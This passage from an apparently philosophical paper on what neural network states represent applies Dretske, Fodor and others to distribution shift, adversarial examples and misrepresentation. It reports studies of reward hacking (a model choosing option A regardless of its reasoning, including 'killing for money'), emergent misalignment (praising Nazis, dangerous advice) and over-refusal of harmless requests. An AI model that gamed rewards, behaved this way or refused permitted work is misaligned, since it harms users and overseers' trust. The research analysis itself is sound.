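The networks' accuracy differed far more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet their accuracy was similar, but they often gave different answers. Two of the networks disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with about a quarter of the ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since networks that are often wrong have more ways to disagree. But D'Amour and colleagues found similar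 differences in systems meant for practical use. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease, again varying only the starting weights in the last stage of training. The networks' results varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test.

If what a state means depends on what it responds to, then training data alone do not fix meaning, because these 50 networks had the same data and responded differently. This is compatible with a learning-period account, since Dretske was interested in what the learner became sensitive to, not just in what the teacher showed. But applying the account then requires looking inside each network to find what it became sensitive to, and accuracy figures don't help much with that. They show that the networks came to respond to different properties, or to weigh the same ones differently, but not what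 those properties were.

### Patterns that people do not notice

All these experiments separate properties that somebody thought of separating. Training data may contain others that nobody would think of. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Many researchers saw them as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations often exploit patterns that really do predict the right label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for one of their main experiments:

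1. They took a training photograph, of a frog for example, and altered it very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as something else, such as a horse.
2. They labelled the altered photograph "horse", although anyone looking at it would still see a frog.
3. They did the same throughout the training set, so that the labels looked wrong to a human eye.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on normal ones with the correct labels.

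When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network still classified 63.3 per cent of the normal photographs correctly. Guessing would get 10 per cent right, and a network with normal training got 95.3 per cent. If the alterations were mere glitches, the new network should have learned nothing useful. In a harder version, the researchers gave every photograph in a class the same wrong label, so that frogs were always labelled "horse", for example. Anything the network learned from the visible frogs would then lower its test score, but it still got 43.7 per cent right. The faint alterations must therefore resemble something in real photographs of horses.

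The horse network's data offer at least one more candidate besides "horse" and "large animal on grass", a faint pattern of pixels that tends to accompany horses. This pattern is a little like the pattern of light on the retina that Dretske had to keep out of the content of R, except that a network can use the pixel pattern when no horse is present. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner asks whether to regard such patterns as real features of the world or as artifacts. Success on new photographs can't settle that question, because a by-product of how cameras work could predict the label as well as a feature of horses could.

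Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that not every adversarial example works like this. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, confirmed the main result but also found what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit a blind spot in one network. They deliberately made alterations that fooled one network but not others with the same training. Small changes such as flipping or cropping the picture then restored the original answer about 86 per cent of the time, whereas with ordinary adversarial examples the network still gave the wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time after such changes. There is probably no sharp line between the two kinds, but an account that ties content to training can treat them differently, because only the predictive patterns were in the training data for the network to learn.

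### Language models and the letter A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built something close to CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers, which were always in position A. A model could therefore earn the reward either by doing the maths or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answer positions shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and it chose A 94 per cent of the time. Some larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept most of their accuracy after the same training.

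Because a language model writes out its reasoning, we can see a little more than its final choice. One question was how much more one box of juice cost than another. The model worked out the correct difference, 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered A. Another language model classified about 66 per cent of this model's answers as having reasoning that supported the right solution but a wrong choice. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19 per cent. In these cases the model could still find the answer after training, but position controlled which option it chose. Dretske's later account might treat the states behind the reasoning quite differently from those behind the choice, because recruitment depends on control over behaviour.

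The researchers also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After the biased training, the most susceptible model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. This was only one question, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the position of the options controlled the choice. If the researchers had not swapped the options, the model could easily have seemed to prefer killing.

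Adding the missing cases later did not always fix the problem. After 200 further steps of training with shuffled answers, some models returned to normal. But the most susceptible model still chose killing 70 per cent of the time when killing was option A, and after two of its three training runs it still chose A on about 84 per cent of a small set of general-knowledge questions. In CoinRun, the moved coins were present from the start of training, which may be why so few were enough, but the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

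### Changing the prompts used in training

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether we can predict what a network will learn just from knowing which properties went together in training and how often. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, and the model went on to use both in its replies to unrelated questions. They then trained a second model on the same problems and answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each one. When tested without the instruction, this model replied in English and still often used capitals. Training with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses" had the reverse effect, and the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals.

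Spanish and capitals always appeared together in all three cases, so their co-occurrence can't explain the difference. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes one of the traits unsurprising. Telling the model that it always speaks Spanish already makes Spanish words highly probable, so they add little to the loss and do little to change the weights. Capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns to use them. Similarly, Rescorla's rats learned about a tone only if it made a shock more likely. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to use capitals, so the method isn't perfectly selective.

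The same method affects a stranger kind of generalization, called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. On the standard tests, neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a good reason, such as teaching a class. Changing the request apparently changed what the models learned from identical answers.

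The effect is real but varies across models and datasets. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and it appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Other researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the effect, but this recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

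Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment that the standard tests had missed. They reworded the usual questions to resemble the requests in the training data and put them to GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version. The share of misaligned answers rose from almost nothing to 7.1 per cent. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were safe. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

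The safe recipes are the missing cases here, and including them tied the bad behaviour to fish and the sea rather than simply removing it. Something similar happened when the researchers mixed flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 90 per cent flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 25 per cent when an instruction asked for the answer as code. The accidental circumstances of these models' training help to control their responses, whereas the village where the woman at the hedge saw her first horses does not help to control hers.

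Whether a prompt is similar to the training data seems to depend on the model as well as the words. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. The smaller of two Qwen2.5 models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without any instruction and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training instruction. The researchers then tried many other instructions and measured how closely the activations each one produced resembled those from training. This similarity predicted the rate of misaligned answers with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. In a version of the experiment with capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24, so similarity between the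 texts was not a useful predictor there.

Much of this similarity is in place before the fine-tuning begins. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave worse answers to questions that were closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before the narrow training to predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would be. This is another reason to count every stage of training as part of a model's learning period.

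These correlations are more direct evidence about a network's internal states than behavioural tests are, because they involve activations and not just outputs. But Kwon and colleagues say their results don't establish that the similarity causes the bad answers. To establish that, researchers would have to change the activations directly and see whether the answers changed too, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

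## Which responses under distribution shift count as errors

Suppose engineers train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, on 2,000 photographs taken in daylight. A thousand show horses and have the label "horse". The other thousand show dogs, sheep, goats and other animals, and have the label "other". None shows a cow. By the end of training, the network labels all 2,000 correctly. The engineers then freeze its weights, and a farmer installs it in a camera. At dusk one day, it labels a cow "horse".

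Let H be the pattern of activations that produced the output "horse". Whether H misrepresented the cow depends on what H represents, and the accounts of content disagree on that. Knowing what changed between training and use also helps, because several kinds of change can cause a wrong answer.

### Four kinds of shift

Engineers describe distribution shift with probabilities. Let x be an input and y its correct label, and let p denote probabilities in training and q probabilities in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses this notation to define three types of shift, which cover the first three cases below.

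**Familiar inputs at new frequencies.** Here q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Horses look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. Suppose that on new daylight photographs the network answers "horse" for 98 per cent of horses and 2 per cent of other animals. If half the animals are horses, as in training, 98 per cent of its "horse" answers are right. If only one animal in a hundred is a horse, the figure is

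(0.01 × 0.98) / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.33.

It still recognises each sort of animal exactly as well as before, but the shift has made an old kind of mistake more common, so two thirds of its "horse" answers are now wrong.

**New inputs under the same correct rule.** Here q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The cow at dusk is another example. Both the animal and the light are new, but the labelling rule already covers cows, which are "other" in any light.

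**A changed rule.** The inputs have the same distribution, q(x) = p(x), but their correct answers have changed, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023, which may answer that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, although he has moved to Inter Miami. The farmer could change the rule for the camera by deciding that ponies should count as "other".

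The training categories do not settle how every new input should be classified. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term "semantic shift" for inputs from classes that were missing from training. A network whose only labels are "horse", "dog", "sheep" and "goat" has no right answer to give for a cow. A mule is a harder case, because the engineers may never have decided whether "horse" includes mules. If they didn't, neither answer breaks an existing rule.

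### Three standards of error

By the designers' standard, the answer about the cow is plainly wrong, because the engineers wanted a network that recognises horses.

The training objective was to reduce the loss on 2,000 labelled photographs. The farmer's photograph has no label, so the formula gives no loss for it and the objective does not determine whether the answer was wrong. CoinRun's reward program, by contrast, also scores behaviour on new levels.

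The remaining standard is the content of the internal state, H. The network has misrepresented the cow if H means "horse", but not if H means "horse or cow at dusk".

These standards often conflict. When the farmer reclassifies ponies, the output "horse" for a pony becomes wrong for the farmer's purposes, but it still fits the training objective. H is presumably still correct too, since nothing inside the network has changed. Or suppose that H means "large animal on grass". A horse on a beach does not activate H, so the network outputs "other". The designers would count that as an error, but H has not misrepresented anything. Engineers usually measure error rates against the labels, which stand in for what the designers wanted. A high error rate under distribution shift is therefore weak evidence of misrepresentation.

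### What the accounts imply about the cow

The table applies the main accounts of content to H. It leaves aside whether H is about animals or only about photographs of them.

| Account | Content of H | Is the answer about the cow a misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's 1981 account, going by the training record alone | "Horse in daylight" | Yes, but a horse at dusk would be one too |
| Dretske's 1981 account, including what would have set off H | "Horse or cow at dusk" | No |
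| Learned functions | "Horse" or "horse-shaped animal" | No verdict |
| Prinz's first causes | "Horse" | Yes |
| Buckner's forward-looking content | None assigned | No verdict |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | "Horse", if the cow's effect on H depends on the horse's and not the reverse | Yes on that condition, otherwise no verdict |

The 1981 account has two rows because Fodor's objection is about which of them Dretske is entitled to. Dretske's best reply, though incomplete, was to keep the lighting fixed at the daylight of the lessons. The engineers can then find out what H means by showing the network a cow at noon. If it answers "other", H means "horse" and the evening's answer was an error. If it answers "horse", H means "horse or cow", and the network is like the person who confuses foxes with dogs even in good light. Either result is possible because the training set contained no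 cows, so nothing in it taught the network to tell cows from horses.

On the account based on learned functions, H means whatever explains why training gave it control of the output. Cows played no part in that, so H doesn't mean "horse or cow at dusk". But horses and their shape occurred together in training, and both help explain H's control, so H could mean either. If H means the shape, then responding to a cow in bad light may not be an error, because the cow may well have that shape.

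Prinz's account yields the clearest verdict, though perhaps too easily. Training usually combines the changes from a batch of photographs, so H may have had no single first cause. Still, only horses had the label "horse", so the first cause was presumably some horse. But it was also a horse-shaped animal, and Prinz's test for separating kinds from appearances has problems.

Buckner's account gives no verdict because Buckner sets aside networks that learn from labels, as this one did.

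To test for asymmetric dependence, the engineers could retrain one copy of the network to reject cows at dusk and see whether horses still set off H. They could retrain another copy to stop responding to horses and see whether cows at dusk also stop setting off H. If both happen, the dependence looks one-sided, as Fodor requires. But there are many ways to make a network stop responding to horses, and some might leave its response to cows intact, which is Cummins's objection about mice and shrews. Retraining also takes time, whereas Fodor's condition concerns what depends on what at a single moment.

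### Errors without a shift

On the 1981 account, H cannot be wrong about the inputs that gave it its content. A network with fixed weights can therefore misrepresent something only if the input differs from those in training. Isaac (2018) bases a theory on a related idea. Information theory assumes ergodicity, which means roughly that a source's statistics over one long stretch are representative of the whole source. Isaac argues that possible violations of this assumption suggest a new way to explain misrepresentation naturalistically.

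Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, thinks it is a mistake to tie error to unusual conditions. Perhaps nothing has the colours we see. Our experience of colour would then always be wrong in the same way. It would still be useful, since you can find your car by looking for red even if the car isn't really red. Theories that explain content by what a state tracks in some favoured set of conditions make this sort of error nearly impossible. Mendelovici objects that a theory of content should not settle whether colours exist.

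The objection seems weaker for the classifier. If all thousand photographs labelled "horse" had shown mules, it would be natural to say that H means "mule" and that only the label is wrong. It is much less natural to say that our experience of red must be accurate because we learned it from tomatoes.

### Whether the frequencies in the data matter

On the 1981 account, the number of cows in the training data hardly matters, because a single cow that set off H would do as much damage as five hundred. Other philosophers let lower probabilities fix content by comparing them with each other. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one thing tells us about another. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories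 of Content and Mental Representation*, reduce the proposal to two inequalities. A state Rᵢ represents a kind of thing Sᵢ if and only if

1. P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other kind of thing Sⱼ, and
2. P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ.

The first inequality compares things by how reliably they set off the state, while the second compares states by how good a sign they are of the thing.

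Suppose the engineers test the finished classifier in all sorts of light and find that H occurs for 95 per cent of horses, 90 per cent of cows at dusk and 5 per cent of cows by day. H passes the first test for "horse" because 0.95 is greater than 0.90, and the second because a horse is more likely given H than given the pattern behind "other". Producing H for a cow at dusk is therefore an error, even though the network does so nine times out of ten. But the result is fragile, because if H occurred for 96 per cent of cows at dusk, "cow at dusk" would beat "horse" on the first test.

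Chris Eliasmith's version avoids this problem. His *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* (2005) distinguishes two ways to study a neural response r to a stimulus s. An observer who shows an animal something and records its neurons measures P(r | s). The animal has only its own neurons to go on, so the relevant probability from its perspective is P(s | r). Eliasmith credits Dretske with discussing the second probability but objects to his requirement that it equal 1.

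In *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005), Eliasmith proposes that a state refers to the set of causes on which it depends most, statistically, "under all stimulus conditions", leaving out causes within the nervous system itself. If D(R, S) is the degree of dependence between state R and causes S over all those conditions, then R refers to S when

D(R, S) > D(R, S′) for every rival set of causes S′.

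His example of an error is a cat that sets off someone's "dog" state. In the present conditions the state depends most on the cat, but over all conditions it depends most on dogs. "Cow at dusk" cannot be a rival because it has a condition built into it. We have to compare horses with cows in every light, and H barely responds to cows by day.

We still need to weight the conditions in "all conditions", because the result may depend on how much dusk we include. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, notes that in practice researchers use a neutral context and assume that conditions favouring one option balance those favouring another. That assumption fails for a camera that a farmer switches on only in the evening.

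Artiga and Sebastián object that these theories cannot allow for a state that is wrong most of the time. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators leave them alone for that reason. Suppose that a predator's state R occurs for 60 per cent of the bees it meets and 60 per cent of the droneflies, and that 40 per cent of these insects are bees and 60 per cent are droneflies. By Bayes' theorem, the probabilities of each insect given R are in proportion to

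- bee: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- dronefly: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Droneflies therefore cause 60 per cent of the tokens of R. Yet R surely means "bee", or something like "dangerous insect", because otherwise we couldn't explain why the predator passes up harmless food. Artiga and Sebastián object that on such theories you could change what an animal's state means "by simply killing some bees".

That complaint is right about any theory on which a state means whatever is likeliest given the state. With 60 per cent bees and 40 per cent droneflies, such a theory would switch from "dronefly" to "bee". The complaint is less fair to Usher, whose first inequality compares the response rates, which are both 0.6 however many bees die. Usher chose the inequalities partly to deal with frequent false alarms. The example still hurts his theory, because a tie does not satisfy the first inequality. Artiga and Sebastián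 add that bees might evolve to look less like typical bees, to avoid being confused with their imitators. Droneflies would then set off R more reliably than bees do.

Frequencies also enter Usher's theory through the second inequality. Suppose a different network has two patterns, H and K, that each occur for 80 per cent of horses. H also occurs for 40 per cent of cows, and K for 40 per cent of dogs.

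| Photographs | P(horse given H) | P(horse given K) | Better sign of a horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 horses, 100 dogs, 50 cows | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/120 ≈ 0.67 | H |
| 100 horses, 100 dogs, 200 cows | 80/160 = 0.50 | 80/120 ≈ 0.67 | K |

Adding 150 photographs of cows shifts the content "horse" from H to K, although no weight in the network has changed. H then has no content, because horses still activate it more reliably than cows do.

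Engineers often rebalance a dataset by copying photographs of rare animals or leaving out some photographs of common ones. If they do this before training, the network may learn to respond differently, so its states could reasonably differ in content. Rebalancing the dataset after training leaves the network unchanged, so it would be strange if this changed what the network's states mean. To avoid that result, a statistical theory has to specify which frequencies count. Those in the training data are an obvious choice, but using them brings back the learning period, which the statistical theories were meant to do without.

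Usher prefers to rely on what a state responds to now. He describes monkeys that learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to sort the same pictures another way, for example by leg length. Some cells that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals. Usher thinks these cells now represent long-legged animals, whereas a theory based on history probably implies that they still represent cats. The same question arises when developers fine-tune a model. Here Usher's answer is more plausible, though a historical theory could also yield it if the retraining counts as a new learning period.

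### Calling an internal state mistaken

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the states inside a network do and stand for, face the disjunction problem in their work. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue, describes a hypothetical network in which a cow at night sometimes sets off the activation pattern for horses. Researchers often look for a pattern that occurs if and only if horses are involved, and this one would fail that test. They might conclude that it stands for several unrelated things, when the network has made a mistake. One remedy in the dialogue is to ask what training selected the pattern to do.

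A reader commenting on the dialogue suggests looking at the network's predictions instead. If the pattern leads the network to predict a horse when the light goes on, and there is a cow, the network was wrong. If the network predicts brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal confidence, the pattern may mean "horse or cow at night". This test would work well for a network that fills in the dark parts of a picture, but it can't help with the farmer's classifier, which outputs one word and predicts nothing further.

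*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from Harding for when activations represent a feature: they carry information about it, the model uses them, and they could misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses criteria similar to the first two but leaves the third out of its tests. That seems sensible in practice, because nobody can check whether a state misrepresents something before knowing what the state is about.

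In neuroscience, Pohl et al. (2026) distinguish between a response being sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and used elsewhere in the brain. H is sensitive to horses and the network uses it, but it isn't specific to horses, because the cow also activated it. We would find the same lack of specificity whether H means "horse" and responded to the cow by mistake, or means something broader and responded correctly.

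*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a standard for error that goes beyond a state's own responses. Imagine a network that almost perfectly carries out a simple algorithm for telling whether two shapes are the same. For one pair of different shapes, the part that compares them behaves as if they were the same, and the network gives the wrong label. It is natural to say that this part has misrepresented the shapes, and that this helps to explain the wrong label. But a more complicated algorithm, with an exception for that pair, would, like quus, fit everything the network does, and the part's state would then count as correct. We need a further reason to prefer the simple algorithm, such as that nothing in training favoured the exception.

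To call H mistaken about the cow, researchers need evidence of what H represents other than its response to the cow. The training data would show whether cows helped shape H. Copies of the network saved during training would show what H responded to as it gained control of the output. Researchers should also change H directly and see whether the network's answer changes, because the mistake may lie in some other state.

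### A model that refuses a harmless request

Suppose developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, and it refuses a user who asks "how to kill the lights in the room". Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProSafePrune*, use this request as an example of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that contain alarming words. The request is new, but the developers' existing rule covers it, since they never meant to forbid switching off lamps. Other new requests are less clear. If a user asks for letters in the voice of a dead parent, and the developers have no policy on this, a refusal isn't yet an error by their standard.

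The model may have a state that means "harmful" and have misapplied it to the request about the lights. Or it may have learned a different concept, such as "contains violent words", and applied it correctly. It could also have represented the request as harmless and refused anyway.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports this last possibility for some refusals. The researchers compared a model's activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the request. When the model refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point, but those for refused harmful requests at the second.

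*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports an experiment that changed the activations directly. The researchers followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No". This is fairly good evidence of two separate states, because it involves interventions as well as correlations.

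Chen and colleagues reach a different diagnosis, using probes trained to tell safe requests from harmful ones. They applied the probes to harmless requests with alarming words. In LLaMA-2-7B, the early layers made these requests look harmful, the middle layers separated them better, and the deeper layers made them look harmful again. It refused 38.5 per cent of the requests in one such test set. LLaMA-3-8B, whose deeper layers showed much less of this effect, refused 10.5 per cent.

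The two findings may be compatible, since the researchers looked at different places in the models and Chen and colleagues averaged activations over the whole request. A probe also has its own disjunction problem. If nearly all the harmful requests used to train it contained violent words, it may have learned to detect those words, and its response to "kill the lights" would be weak evidence about whether the model represents harm.

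Whether the model misapplied "harmful" also depends on its training. If violent words and harm always occurred together in the training requests, both help explain why the state came to control refusals, and the account based on learned functions cannot settle whether the model made an error, just as with the horse and its shape. If training included many requests like the one about the lights, paired with helpful answers, then violent words alone do not explain why the state controls refusals, and there is a good case that the state means "harmful" and misfired.

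*Conceptual Flux* would reject the choice between these diagnoses. It argues that no naturalistic theory of content allows for misrepresentation, and that what we call correcting an error is dropping one concept and adopting a more useful one. On this view, developers who retrain the model replace its concept. That describes the retraining well enough, but it doesn't help them decide whether the old state was nearly right or about something else altogether.

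*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the right repair depends on what failed. If the model's representation of harm is intact but its later use has failed, developers should repair the connection between the representation and its use. If the representation itself is poor, they need more or better safety data. Developers cannot tell which has happened from refusal rates alone, and the researchers withdrew their own attempt to find out with a probe.

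A successful repair doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues removed small parts of LLaMA-2-7B's weights that made harmless requests look harmful. The model then answered an average of 84.5 per cent of harmless requests across four test sets, up from 49.2 per cent, while its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests fell only from 100 to 98.5 per cent and from 96 to 94 per cent. The repair could have helped whether the state meant "harmful" or "contains violent words".

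The difference between the two possibilities would matter if developers used the state to monitor requests, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* proposes. If the state means "harmful" and is sometimes wrong, they can keep it and correct the errors. If it means "contains violent words", it will miss a politely worded request for help with a poisoning. The developers would then need training examples that include both harmless requests that sound violent and harmful ones that sound ordinary.
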